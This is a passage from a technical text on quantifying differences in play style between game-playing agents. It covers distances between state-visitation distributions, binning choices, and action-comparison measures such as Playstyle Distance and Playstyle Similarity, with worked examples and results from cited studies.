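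The number of possible codes is only an upper limit on the number in use. In Lin's tests on 10,000 photographs, encoders with 2²⁰ possible codes used between 4,011 and 6,757 of them, depending on the number of groups in the code and the number of codebook entries per group. With 6,757 codes in use, the average bin held only about 1.5 photographs.

Bins with few entries give poor estimates of what an agent does. If A and B each visit a bin once, each agent's estimated probability of advancing there is either 0 or 1. Even if both advance half the time, they will appear to be opposites in half of such bins. A minimum-count threshold removes these cases by keeping a bin only if both agents have at least t decisions in it. A threshold of one keeps every shared bin.

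The 2024 follow-up used the 25 TORCS styles again, and its results show how the threshold interacts with bin size.

| Possible codes | At least two decisions each | No threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 73.3% | 66.5% |
| 256⁶⁴ (the largest) | 4.3% | 60.9% |
| One bin and both sizes above, combined | 77.3% | 77.5% |

A single bin scored 35.1 per cent. The threshold improved the result with 2²⁰ codes by removing unreliable bins, but it made the measure no better than guessing with the largest code space, because hardly any bins had two decisions from each agent. Even with 2²⁰ codes, it cut accuracy from 93.7 to 79.2 per cent in a different racing game, where 24 human players had each been told to keep to a particular style.

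The combined version averages the distances from the three sizes. It outperformed 2²⁰ codes alone with all three encoders the researchers tested, and it does not require picking one size or setting a threshold.

Combining sizes does not always give the best accuracy. The same paper tried to identify 200 human Go players, using 100 games from each as the reference and another 100 as the fresh sample. A code space of 4⁸ (65,536) codes identified 97 per cent of them from the first ten moves of each game, but only 50 per cent from whole games, where positions vary much more. A larger space of 16⁸ codes identified 96.5 per cent from whole games. Combining three sizes identified 90 per cent, so including a bad size lowered accuracy, but much less than using it alone would have.

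These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because they describe particular encoders from 2021 and 2024 on fairly simple games. Lin's 2025 dissertation combines the two sets of experiments and adds the tests of action prediction and noise. It presents using several bin sizes at once as the solution to the trade-off between coarse and fine bins, which does not depend on the encoder.

### Fixing the bins in advance

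An evaluator who tries several sets of bins on A and B can get almost any answer. The agents differ greatly when the bins are the four areas, don't differ when the bins are flanks and middle, and look completely different when the bins are exact positions. The evaluator should therefore fix the bins before seeing the comparison. If the bins need tuning, the evaluator can run the identification task on other agents or on games set aside for tuning, and then keep the bins fixed.

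Both agents' positions need to be sorted into the same bins. If an evaluator orders A's positions from left to right and cuts them into four equal groups, then does the same separately for B, each agent will have a quarter of its decisions in every bin, and the results won't show the difference in where they play. Matusch and colleagues avoided this in their main analysis by using data from all agents together to set each pixel's brightness cut-offs. Kanervisto and colleagues' pooled clusters serve the same purpose. A small drawback of pooling is that adding another agent later changes the bins, so the earlier comparisons have to be redone.

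It also helps to report results at several bin sizes, chosen in advance. For A and B, these could be the whole map, the four areas and a finer grid within each area. A difference that shows up at several sizes is less likely to result from where the boundaries fall. A difference that shows up at only one size may still be real, as the four areas show, but it needs an explanation of what the other sizes merge or split.

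For each bin size, the report should give the number of bins each agent visited, the number they shared, any minimum count, and the percentage of each agent's decisions that the shared bins cover. In the running example, the four shared bins cover every decision by both agents. If the shared bins in a finer grid covered only 5 per cent of decisions, a comparison of actions would describe only that 5 per cent.

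## Comparing the states two agents visit

Agents A and B win about equally often, but A makes 40 per cent of its decisions on the left of the map, while B makes 40 per cent on the right. Once the states are grouped into bins, we can express that difference as a single number. The formulas for doing this differ in how they treat bins that only one agent visited and in whether they account for the distance between bins.

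### Counting visits

In the running example, the visitation distribution d(b) is the share of an agent's decisions, pooled across all its games, that fall in bin b. Every game has 10 decisions, so all games influence d(b) equally. If games vary in length, longer games have more influence.

Reinforcement learning theory often uses a discounted form, in which each decision counts a little less than the one before. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of how agents learn by watching others, define it for a state s as

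d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s)

where t counts decisions from 0 and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1 if the game never ends. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to only 0.65 in a game of 10 decisions and to 0.99 in a game of 40, so for games that end we have to rescale the shares.

Suppose an agent plays one game of 10 decisions, all on the left, and one of 40 decisions, all on the right. Its visitation distribution is 20% left and 80% right if we weight every decision equally, but 50% left and 50% right if we weight every game equally.

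| Way of counting | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all decisions | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average the shares of the two games | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Discount with γ = 0.9, then rescale | 0.40 | 0.60 |

We can pool visits across games to find where the agent makes most of its decisions, or average over games to count each one equally. Discounting gives more weight to the opening. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, notes that discounting suits tasks that continue indefinitely, which most games do not. It also points out that counting decisions doesn't measure time. In a real-time game, an agent that makes one decision in the base and then waits there for a minute has made one visit, and we would have to weight each decision by its duration to account for the wait.

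Game length alone can also create a difference. If two agents play the same opening but one wins sooner, a larger share of its decisions will fall in the opening bins. The agents do play differently, but the larger share doesn't mean that the quicker winner prefers those positions.

The visitation distribution depends on the game as well as on the agent. The discounted form satisfies

d(s) = (1 − γ) × p(s) + γ × Σ d(s′) × π(a | s′) × T(s | s′, a)

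where p(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a. A state's share comes partly from games that start there and partly from play that arrives from other states. A single different choice early on can therefore shift the shares of everything that follows, even if two agents behave identically after it. The opponent is part of T, which is why both agents need to face the same one.

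A heatmap of positions shows an agent's visitation distribution on the map, and it is often the best thing to look at first. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained four policies one after another to control two soldiers against a stronger enemy in the strategy game StarCraft. They rewarded each new policy for reaching states unlike those of the earlier ones. All four won at least 99.6 per cent of their games on average, but their heatmaps were clearly different. Because the training rewarded such differences, the result shows that they are possible at almost identical win rates, but not how often they arise without that reward.

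### Distances between two distributions

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(b) − Q(b)|

For A and B this is

½ × (|0.4 − 0.1| + |0.3 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.2|) = 0.30

To match B's distribution, 30 per cent of A's decisions would have to move to other bins. If we pick one decision at random, equally likely to be A's or B's, and see only its bin, the best guess about which agent made it is right (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 65 per cent of the time.

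Total variation distance works for any categories. *Amadeus* (2026) compares simulated chess games between particular pairs of players with 1,609 real games that those pairs played. It calculates one distance for wins, draws and losses and another for opening families, such as the Sicilian Defence. Separate distances are sensible because a simulation could reproduce a pair's results but not their openings, or vice versa.

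Kullback-Leibler divergence comes from information theory:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(b) × log₂ (P(b) / Q(b))

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits needed to record P's bins with a code designed for Q. From A to B it is 0.4 × log₂ 4 + 0.1 × log₂ ¼ = 0.60 bits, since the centre and the base contribute nothing. The two directions generally give different answers, but here the divergence from B to A is also 0.60 bits because A's and B's shares are mirror images.

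Empty bins are a more serious problem. If A visited a bin that B never did, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. One of A's 10,000 decisions is enough to cause this, and with fine bins it would happen in nearly every comparison. Kanervisto and colleagues had so many empty bins that they used total variation instead of Kullback-Leibler divergence for their binned comparisons.

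A common fix is to add a few imaginary visits to every bin, but the divergence then depends on how many we add. Suppose B never went left and made those decisions on the right instead, so that its shares were 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The divergence from A to B is 4.6 bits if we add one imaginary visit to each of B's bins, and 3.2 bits if we add ten.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each agent with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

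JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P ‖ M) + ½ × KL(Q ‖ M)

M is above zero wherever either agent has been, so the result is always finite, as Lin notes. For A and B, M is 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, and

KL(A ‖ M) = 0.4 × log₂ (0.4 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.139

KL(B ‖ M) is the same, again because the two distributions are mirror images, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.139 bits. If two agents are equally likely to have made a decision, identifying which one did takes 1 bit of information, and knowing the decision's bin provides 0.139 bits on average.

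| Measure | A and B | A and a B that never goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Kullback-Leibler, A to B | 0.60 bits | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler, B to A | 0.60 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.139 bits | 0.305 bits |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The last row is the square root of the row above it. The root matters when comparing more than two agents because it is a true distance, so the distance between two agents is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The divergence itself lacks this property. For example, one agent might always play on the left, another always on the right, and a third equally on both sides. The divergence between the first two is 1 bit, but their divergences from the third add up to only 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 bits. With square roots, the distance between the first two is still 1, but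 the sum is 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.12. The root is therefore the better choice for clustering agents or drawing a map of them.

Published values sometimes use different units. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a benchmark for language models in strategic games, uses natural logarithms, so its divergences run from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69. On that scale, the divergence between A and B is 0.096, and dividing by log 2 converts it to 0.139 bits. A report should also say whether it gives the divergence (0.139) or the distance (0.37), because the two are easy to confuse.

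### Coverage and entropy

Some common measures describe one agent at a time. Coverage is the number of bins an agent visited divided by the number it could have visited. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its decisions:

H = −Σ d(b) × log₂ d(b)

The entropy is zero if all decisions fall in the same bin, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of bins, if the decisions are spread evenly across the bins.

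The difference between two agents' entropies can be zero even when the agents favour different areas. A and B both visited all four areas, so each has 100 per cent coverage. Their entropies are also equal, at 1.85 bits out of a possible 2, because the formula uses only the sizes of the shares and not the bins they belong to. A's shares of 0.4 on the left and 0.1 on the right give the same total as B's 0.1 on the left and 0.4 on the right. Unequal entropies therefore show that two agents' distributions differ, but equal entropies don't show that the agents go to the same places.

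*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) applies both measures to people steering a robot arm to push shaped pegs into matching holes. One group saw the full camera images, while the "blindfolded" group saw them with the hole masked out and had to find the right angle by trial and error. Both groups completed the task. The fully informed group turned the arm through 14 per cent of a full circle on average, and the blindfolded group through 25 per cent. With the angles sorted into 20 bins, the groups' entropies were 3.18 and 3.45 bits respectively.

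The blindfolded group also took about twice as many steps per peg. Coverage can only rise as a recording gets longer, so some of the gap reflects the longer attempts. To compare how widely two agents explore, it helps to calculate coverage over the same number of decisions for each.

An agent can have high entropy because it explores methodically or because it is lost, so high entropy is not good in itself. In a further test, Zisselman and colleagues replaced the mask with random noise in the images. As the noise increased, the entropy of the demonstrations rose from 3.17 to 3.46 bits, but at the strongest setting the demonstrators succeeded in only 58 per cent of attempts.

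Fu and colleagues found an even clearer failure when they used entropy to measure how varied a group of policies was. In a simulated football game, one group of four policies had discovered four different passing patterns, while another group, from four ordinary training runs, kept passing to the same player. The second group had the higher entropy, 0.0397 against 0.0378. They estimated entropy from distances between neighbouring states, so the scale is different. The measure mostly reflected the players' shooting positions, which varied a lot, and an extra pass between nearby players hardly changed it. Fu and colleagues called this "fake diversity" and counted distinct passing routes instead.

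### Policy supervectors

For states with many dimensions, Kanervisto and colleagues replace the bins with the shared clusters described earlier. A policy supervector lists all of one agent's shifted cluster centres. The idea comes from speaker recognition, where the clusters describe sounds and the shifts describe a particular voice.

The distance between agents i and j is

D = ½ × Σₖ wₖ × (μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (μᵢₖ − μⱼₖ)

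where wₖ is the weight of cluster k, μᵢₖ is agent i's centre for it, and Σₖ describes how widely the cluster spreads. Dividing by the spread means that a given shift counts for more in a tight cluster than in a loose one. For example, if a cluster has a weight of 0.5 and a variance of 4 in one dimension, and the two agents' centres are 4 units apart, it adds ½ × 0.5 × 4² / 4 = 1 to the distance. The total is an upper bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agents' clusters. It is the same in both directions and never infinite.

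To test this, Kanervisto and colleagues trained three agents on each of their five control tasks and saved 100 versions of each agent during training. They recorded 200 episodes per version and drew samples of 10 to 100 episodes from them, repeating the draw three times. They measured the distances among the 100 versions. They then checked how much these distances changed from one draw to the next and whether versions with different average returns were also far apart.

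Supervectors gave stable distances even from few episodes. Fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to each agent's states, or training a neural network to tell the agents' states apart, took many more episodes. Binning the states and computing total variation distance captured the differences about as well as supervectors in tasks where it fit in memory. For a game whose state is three or four numbers, there is little reason to use a more complex method.

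Checking a measure against returns is of limited use for agents with similar win rates, because it does not show whether the measure separates agents that get the same return in different ways. Agents with very different returns must behave differently, so a measure should separate them, and this is fairly easy when the agents are saved versions from the start and the end of training.

The method can also miss differences in how often agents visit each area, because the version that Kanervisto and colleagues tested shifts only the centres of the clusters, not their weights. In the running example, suppose each of the four areas were one cluster, and A and B had the same average position within each area. The two agents' cluster centres would then match almost exactly, and the distance would be close to zero, even though A goes left four times as often as B. Smaller, overlapping clusters would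 reduce the problem. The researchers note that the weights could be adapted too, but the distance formula would then have to change.

The method's main strength is that it can handle many policies, and Kanervisto and colleagues used it to map roughly 30,000 saved ones. The training algorithm PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Versions of an agent trained with it often formed a thin trail across the map. Policies from evolutionary methods, which try many random variations, spread over a much wider area.

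### Counting tokens in game logs

*JSON-Bag* (Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) compares agents by counting the entries in saved game states. Many games can already save their state as structured text, for which JSON is a common format. Each entry becomes a token that combines its label with its value, so a player holding two wood in the card game 7 Wonders produces the token "playerResources.Wood.2". The program counts the tokens in all the states of a game and divides by the total, which gives a distribution over tokens. It averages these distributions over many games to get a profile of each agent, then measures the Jensen-Shannon distance between profiles. The saved states contain no explicit record of the players' actions.

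Nguyen and colleagues tested five agents in six tabletop games: a random player, one that looks a single step ahead and three versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible continuations. Each agent played 500 games against copies of itself. The researchers first tried to identify which agent had played a single game, a task in which guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They then compared the distance between two agents' profiles with the agents' policy distance, which is the average difference between their action probabilities over a fixed set of states.

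| Game | Games matched to the right agent | Correlation with policy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Wonders | 74% | 0.88 |
| Dominion | 94% | 0.77 |
| Sea Salt and Paper | 72% | 0.62 |
| Can't Stop | 49% | 0.97 |
| Connect4 | 64% | 0.62 |
| Dots and Boxes | 51% | 0.81 |

The correlations are encouraging for a method that requires almost no knowledge of the game. However, five agents make only ten pairs per game. A few pairs of very different agents, such as a random player and a tree search, can produce a high correlation even if the method doesn't rank similar agents correctly. Can't Stop has the highest correlation and the lowest matching accuracy. Each profile also describes the agent and its opponent together, because the games were recorded in self-play.

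Nguyen and colleagues also found a negative control, a case where a good measure should report little or no difference. In Dots and Boxes, neither the tokens nor a set of hand-chosen features distinguished one of the tree-search agents from the agent that looks one step ahead. These two agents also had the smallest policy distance of any pair in that game, and each won about half of their 200 games against each other. The even score would prove little by itself, but the small policy distance suggests that the measure showed no difference because the agents hardly differed.

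Identical distributions have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0, which is also what the paper's formula gives. The value of 1 in the paper's text is an error.

The method did worst where the token labels obscured a simple feature. In Dots and Boxes, the agent could be identified 61 per cent of the time from the number of turns alone, but only 51 per cent of the time from all the tokens together. The tokens include the turn count, but each count is a separate token, so "turnCount.8" is no more similar to "turnCount.12" than to "turnCount.80".

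### How far apart the states are

The same problem affects every measure that depends only on overlap. Suppose a third agent, C, makes 10 per cent of its decisions on the left, 60 per cent in the centre, 10 per cent on the right and 20 per cent in the base. Its total variation distance from A is 0.30, the same as B's. But compared with A, C has shifted some of its decisions to the neighbouring lane, while B has shifted them to the opposite side of the map. Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't use the map either, so shuffling the names of the bins in the same way for both agents would change neither measure.

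Fu and colleagues illustrate this objection with a small grid that an agent crosses from the top left to the bottom right. One route follows the upper edge, another stays near that edge, and a third goes a quite different way. The second and third routes share no squares with the first except the start and finish, so overlap measures treat them as equally different from it, although most people would say the third is further away.

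Wasserstein distance addresses this by including the cost of moving probability from one bin to another:

W(P, Q) = minimum of Σ m(i, j) × c(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the ground distance between bins i and j, and m(i, j) is the amount of probability that moves from i to j. The amounts leaving each bin must add up to its share in P, and the amounts arriving must add up to its share in Q. If neighbouring lanes are 1 apart, left and right are 2 apart and the base is 1 from every lane, then

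W(A, B) = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

W(A, C) = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

Under Wasserstein distance, the two cases that total variation could not separate differ by a factor of two. Total variation is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which every pair of different bins is 1 apart.

Wasserstein distance can still measure how far apart two agents are when they share no states. Total variation is always 1 in such cases, whether the agents were one square apart throughout the game or on opposite sides of the map. Wasserstein distance is therefore useful for games with continuous positions, where exact states rarely repeat.

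Wasserstein distance requires a choice of ground distance, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a wall separates the left of the map from the right, and the only way around it takes 10 moves. We could set the distance between the two sides to 2, the straight-line distance, or to 10, the number of moves. If the base is as far from the right as the left is, W(A, B) would be 0.6 with the first choice and 3 with the second. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) demonstrates the problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns to reproduce an expert's visitation distribution. Replacing one standard ground distance with another in an existing method based on Wasserstein distance substantially changed the method's performance on simulated robot tasks.

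Yan and colleagues propose learning part of the ground distance from recorded play, so that two states are close if an agent can get from one to the other. This is reasonable for maps and robots but harder to apply to chess, where moving one pawn can turn a winning position into a losing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures assume states are described by meaningful quantities such as positions and speeds. When the only record is an image, the quality of the comparison depends on how well a network has learned to represent it.

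Overlap measures are still useful. With four easily named areas, total variation distance is easy to check by hand, and the table of shares already shows that the difference is between left and right. Wasserstein distance is most useful when there are too many bins to read through and the game has an obvious geometry. The evaluator should fix both the bins and the ground distance before comparing the agents.

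### What is lost when order is dropped

A visitation distribution does not record the order in which an agent visits states. Suppose one agent spends its first five decisions on the left and its last five on the right, while another switches sides after every decision. Both spend half their decisions on each side, so every distance described so far, including Wasserstein, is zero.

Token counts still reflect how long a state lasted, but not when in the game it occurred. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a card held from the start of a game adds more tokens than the same card drawn near the end.

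Counting transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states, captures some of the order in which an agent visits states. Ten decisions contain nine transitions. The agent that changes sides once makes four transitions from left to left, one from left to right and four from right to right. The agent that keeps switching makes five from left to right and four from right to left. The total variation distance between their transition distributions is 0.89, while the distance between their state distributions was zero.

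The discounted version, in the notation of Burnwal and colleagues, is

d(s, s′) = d(s) × Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

so transitions also carry some information about actions. A and B each make 20 per cent of their decisions in the base, but A advances from there 20 per cent of the time and B advances 80 per cent of the time. If advancing always took an agent out of the base and holding kept it there, A would stay for the next decision 80 per cent of the time and B only 20 per cent. The transition counts would show this difference, which the shares of decisions miss.

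Comparing transitions takes more data than comparing states, because k bins have k² possible transitions. Four areas give 16, but the million or so codes that worked well for the racing simulator would give about a trillion. Most would never occur, and two recordings would have few of the rest in common.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, avoid this problem by binning the transitions directly. They join the board before a move to the board after it, which gives 2,304 numbers, compress these to two numbers and lay a 15 by 15 grid over the result. They compare players by the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the 225 grid cells. For 16 world-class players of the twentieth century, the divergence was at most 0.069 between two samples of one player's games and at least 0.101 between samples from different players. The researchers note that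 some of the difference between players may come from changes in opening theory over the century.

They also used the measure to judge programs that imitate these players. Adding a search to the imitation program reduced the share of moves matching the player's from 45.5 to 26.3 per cent, but also lowered the divergence from 0.141 to 0.101. A program can thus resemble a player more closely overall while choosing the same move less often. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that the search and the compression may have smoothed the distributions, which would make them look more alike even if the program resembled the player no more closely.

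Pairs of consecutive states capture only one step of order. An agent that goes left, left, right, left and one that goes left, right, left, left make the same transitions. Longer sequences capture more, so Fu and colleagues applied their Wasserstein measure to four consecutive states at a time. Kanervisto and colleagues tried a neural network that processed whole episodes, but it performed poorly and took four days to train for the walking robot alone.

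Keeping the order of only the events that matter takes less work. To count passing routes, Fu and colleagues recorded which player was nearest the ball, dropped the moments when the ball was travelling, and merged repeats. Each game became a short list of players in the order they had the ball. Someone had to choose to look at passing, but the list is easy to read, and it showed the difference that entropy did not show.

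## Comparing the actions taken in the same states

The simplest way to compare what two agents do is to count how often each takes each action over all its games. This is the same as putting the whole map into one bin, which hides every difference between agents A and B. An agent's overall rate of advancing is its share of decisions in each bin times its probability of advancing there, added up over the bins:

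A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.53

B: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.53

A advances twice as often as B in the centre but only a quarter as often in the base, and these differences cancel out in the totals.

Overall frequencies combine different states, so they can also differ when the agents' policies are the same. Agent C makes more of its decisions in the centre than A does, so if it copied A's probabilities in every area, it would advance 62 per cent of the time.

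In some games, total action counts can help tell agents apart even when states aren't separated. When Lin and colleagues put every state into a single bin in their 2024 tests, they still matched play to the right one of 20 agents every time in Ms. Pac-Man and 25 per cent of the time in Asterix.

### Averaging over bins

We can compare the agents' choices in similar situations by calculating the total variation distance between their action distributions in each shared bin, then averaging over the bins. With only two actions, this distance is the difference between the agents' probabilities of advancing.

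| Bin | Difference in actions | Equal weight | Weight by A's visits | Weight by B's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Base | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The figure of 0.24 means we would have to change 24 per cent of B's decisions to make B choose as A does in the same bins.

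The two kinds of weighting give nearly the same average here, but the averages can differ more when some bins have few visits. Suppose the map had a fifth bin that each agent entered once, where A advanced and B held, so the estimated difference there is 1. Those two decisions out of 20,000 would raise the equally weighted average from 0.25 to 0.40, while the average weighted by visits would stay at 0.24.

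Lin and colleagues compared the two weightings in their 2021 tests on the TORCS racing simulator. Weighting by visits identified a driver's target speed, out of five options, 91 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent with equal weights. When they required at least four decisions per agent in each bin instead of two, the figures were 90 and 83 per cent, which suggests that rarely visited bins caused much of the original gap. Equal weights make sense if rare situations matter as much as common ones, but they need more data.

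### Playstyle Distance

Playstyle Distance, the measure behind those tests, works as follows:

1. Sort both agents' recorded states into bins and keep the shared bins, usually with a minimum count such as two decisions by each agent.
2. Estimate each agent's action distribution in each of these bins. For buttons, this is the share of decisions that went to each button. For continuous controls, such as a steering wheel, it is a bell curve with the same average and spread as the agent's actions.
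3. Calculate the 2-Wasserstein distance D(b) between the two distributions in each bin.
4. Average D(b) over A's decisions in the shared bins, then over B's, and take the mean of the two averages.

As a formula,

d(A, B) = ½ × Σ w_A(b) × D(b) + ½ × Σ w_B(b) × D(b)

where w_A(b) is the share of A's decisions in shared bins that fall in bin b, and w_B(b) is the same for B.

The 2-Wasserstein distance is a version of Wasserstein distance that squares the moving costs before averaging them and takes the square root at the end. For one continuous control with bell-shaped distributions, it is

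D = √((m_A − m_B)² + (s_A − s_B)²)

where m is the average action and s its standard deviation. It therefore captures differences in consistency as well as in the average. Two drivers with the same average steering but standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05, the least and most steering noise in the TORCS tests, are 0.04 apart.

For buttons, Lin and colleagues use the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. For A and B this is √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57 in the centre and 0.85 in the base, so

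d(A, B) = 0.3 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.85 ≈ 0.34

With two actions, the straight-line distance is always √2 times the total variation result (here 0.24), so the choice between them can matter only when there are more actions. For example, two agents that never choose the same button are 1.41 apart if each always presses one button, but only 0.45 apart if each spreads its choices evenly over ten. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases. The straight-line distance is also not a 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the total variation distance if all buttons are equally far apart.

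The same paper tested several distance measures on recordings of six people who each kept to their own way of using a speed boost in a racing game. Random guessing would identify the driver 17 per cent of the time.

| Distance between action distributions | Drivers identified |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (twice total variation) | 95.3% |
| Straight-line distance | 93.1% |
| Kullback-Leibler, average of both directions | 76.8% |
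| Kullback-Leibler, one direction | 37.4% |

Kullback-Leibler divergence probably did badly because the game has 27 possible actions and most bins contain few decisions, which leaves many actions with a count of zero. Total variation distance is simpler than Euclidean distance and did slightly better, so it is a sensible default for comparing button presses.

Playstyle Distance is undefined, rather than large, if the agents have no shared bins. If they share only a few, the weights still add up to 1 over those bins, even if the bins cover little of the play. The distance between A and B would be 0 if they had shared only the left and right of the map, and 0.85 if they had shared only the base. Changing the minimum count can also change the distance. In a small worked example from the paper, raising the minimum from one decision to two removes two of three shared bins and increases the distance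 from 0.94 to 1.23.

### Playstyle Similarity

In their 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues turned the distance into a score of likeness called Playstyle Similarity. It uses the same distance D(b) in each shared bin but combines the bins differently:

similarity = Σ exp(−D(b) / D̄) / (number of bins that A or B visited)

The sum runs over the shared bins, and D̄ is the average of all the distances observed in the comparison. A bin where the agents act identically adds 1 to the sum, a bin with an average difference adds 0.37, and a bin with a very large difference adds almost nothing.

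For A and B, the average over the four bins is 0.35. The scores are 1 on the left and right, 0.20 in the centre and 0.09 in the base, so the similarity is 2.29 / 4 ≈ 0.57. If each agent had also visited one bin that the other never entered, we would divide by 6 and get 0.38.

The exponential is based on the Weber-Fechner law in psychology, under which people become less sensitive to changes as a stimulus grows. The researchers therefore wanted a score that responds most to small distances. They derive exp(−d) from this and a few further assumptions, and treat the result as a probability of similarity. They tested how well the score identifies players but didn't ask people which players seem alike, so its resemblance to human judgment is still an assumption.

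Playstyle Similarity, with several bin sizes combined, identified playing styles with over 90 per cent accuracy in two racing games and seven Atari games. Each sample contained 512 observation-action pairs (each a recorded screen plus the action taken), which is less than half an episode in any of these games.

The score ranges from 0 to 1, but it is hard to interpret because it also depends on how many bins the agents share and which other agents are in the comparison. In TORCS, two samples of the same driving style had a similarity of only 0.075. The drivers' actions in shared bins were very alike, but the samples shared only about 9 per cent of the bins that either had visited. Other agents affect the score through the scaling. If a comparison included agents whose choices differed more, so that D̄ doubled, the similarity of A and B would rise from 0.57 to 0.69 without any change in how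 they play.

Dividing by all visited bins makes the score depend on where agents go as well as what they do there. This helps when an agent's choices determine which states it reaches, but can hurt in games with a lot of luck. In the number puzzle 2048, Playstyle Similarity identified the player only 71 per cent of the time, against 99 per cent for Playstyle Distance, probably because the random tiles lead even the same player to different states in each game. Anyone who uses the score should also report its two factors separately: the average score over the shared bins, and the share of visited bins that both agents visited.

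A variant replaces the exponential with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures the overlap between two action distributions:

overlap = Σ √(π_A(a | b) × π_B(a | b))

It needs no D̄, so adding other agents doesn't change it. It was also more accurate at identifying 200 human Go players from whole games, at 46 per cent against 30 with ten games per player and 97.5 against 94 with a hundred.

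### Putting styles in order

The identification task checks only whether the right agent ranks first. A good measure should also rank the others sensibly, so that a driver aiming for a speed of 60 looks more like one aiming for 65 than one aiming for 80. Lin and colleagues tested this on the grid of 25 TORCS styles.

The test measured how similar one reference style was to a sample of every style in the grid. The grid had five speeds and five noise levels, with one noise level per row and one speed per column. A row or column counted as consistent if similarity fell steadily as the styles moved away from the reference. In the corner case, the reference was the slowest and least noisy style. In the centre case, it was the middle style, so similarity had to fall in both directions.

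| Measure | Corner case, out of 10 | Centre case, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Playstyle Distance, one bin size | 3 | 2 |
| Playstyle Distance, three bin sizes | 5 | 2 |
| Average score over shared bins only | 8 | 2 |
| Share of visited bins that both visited | 5 | 1 |
| Playstyle Similarity | 9 | 3 |

(The paper's summary gives 4 instead of 5 for the distance with three bin sizes, but its detailed values give 5.)

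Playstyle Similarity did best in both cases, but the corner case is weaker evidence for it. The reference there was the least noisy style, so a measure that simply gave noisy drivers lower scores would get every column right. The centre case distinguishes similarity in style from a penalty on noise, and all three consistent results there were rows. Among drivers whose speed differed from the reference, similarity was highest for the least noisy ones, not for those with the reference's noise level. Noisy driving probably makes the action estimates less accurate and scatters the states over more bins, both of which would lower the score. The test therefore supports using the measure to rank speeds, but not noise levels.

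### Asking both agents about the same states

If we can run the agents, we don't need shared bins. We can give both agents the same set of states S and compare their answers:

difference = (1 / |S|) × Σ TV(π_A(· | s), π_B(· | s))

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. Comparing actions state by state also avoids bins that mix different situations. The method works best if the agents' action probabilities are available. Otherwise, we can estimate them by running an agent on the same state many times and counting how often it chooses each action.

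*Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (Bravi, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2018) compares agents' moves in the same states during live play. A main agent plays the game while a shadow agent receives every state the main agent reaches and reports the move it would make. The study covered 18 agents in five simple video games, with 20 games per pairing. Fifteen of the agents used Monte Carlo tree search and differed only in the formula that guided the search.

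The first measure, the agreement percentage, is the share of steps at which both agents choose the same action. It needs a baseline because an agent that picks uniformly at random among n actions will agree with any other agent 1/n of the time, which is 33 per cent in Aliens and 25 per cent in the other four games. Two independent copies of the same agent can also disagree if it chooses actions at random. In the states that A reaches, two copies of A would agree 59 per cent of the time, and A and B would agree 45 per cent of the time. The gap between A and B should therefore be measured from 59 per cent rather than 100, which makes it 14 points instead of 55.

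Agreement also depends on the game. In Camelrace, where the player wins by running right, most pairs of search agents agreed more than 80 per cent of the time. In Racebet2, where moves hardly matter until the end of the race, most pairs agreed about 25 per cent of the time. The agents could therefore agree often in Camelrace without being alike in general, and their disagreement in Racebet2 doesn't show a difference that matters.

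The second measure, decision similarity, compares how the agents search. Many of these agents simulate possible futures before they move, so the researchers recorded how often each agent considered each action. They then calculated the symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two agents' frequencies and averaged it over steps. Despite the name, a value of 0 means that the agents are alike. In Zenpuzzle, the agreement percentages were about the same for every pair, but decision similarity differed clearly between pairs.

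However, agents can consider actions equally often and still choose differently. One agent in the study tries every action once and takes the best, while another picks at random, which the researchers record as considering every action equally. Their decision similarity is 0 by definition, although only one of them plans its moves. The measure can therefore supplement a comparison of actions but not replace it.

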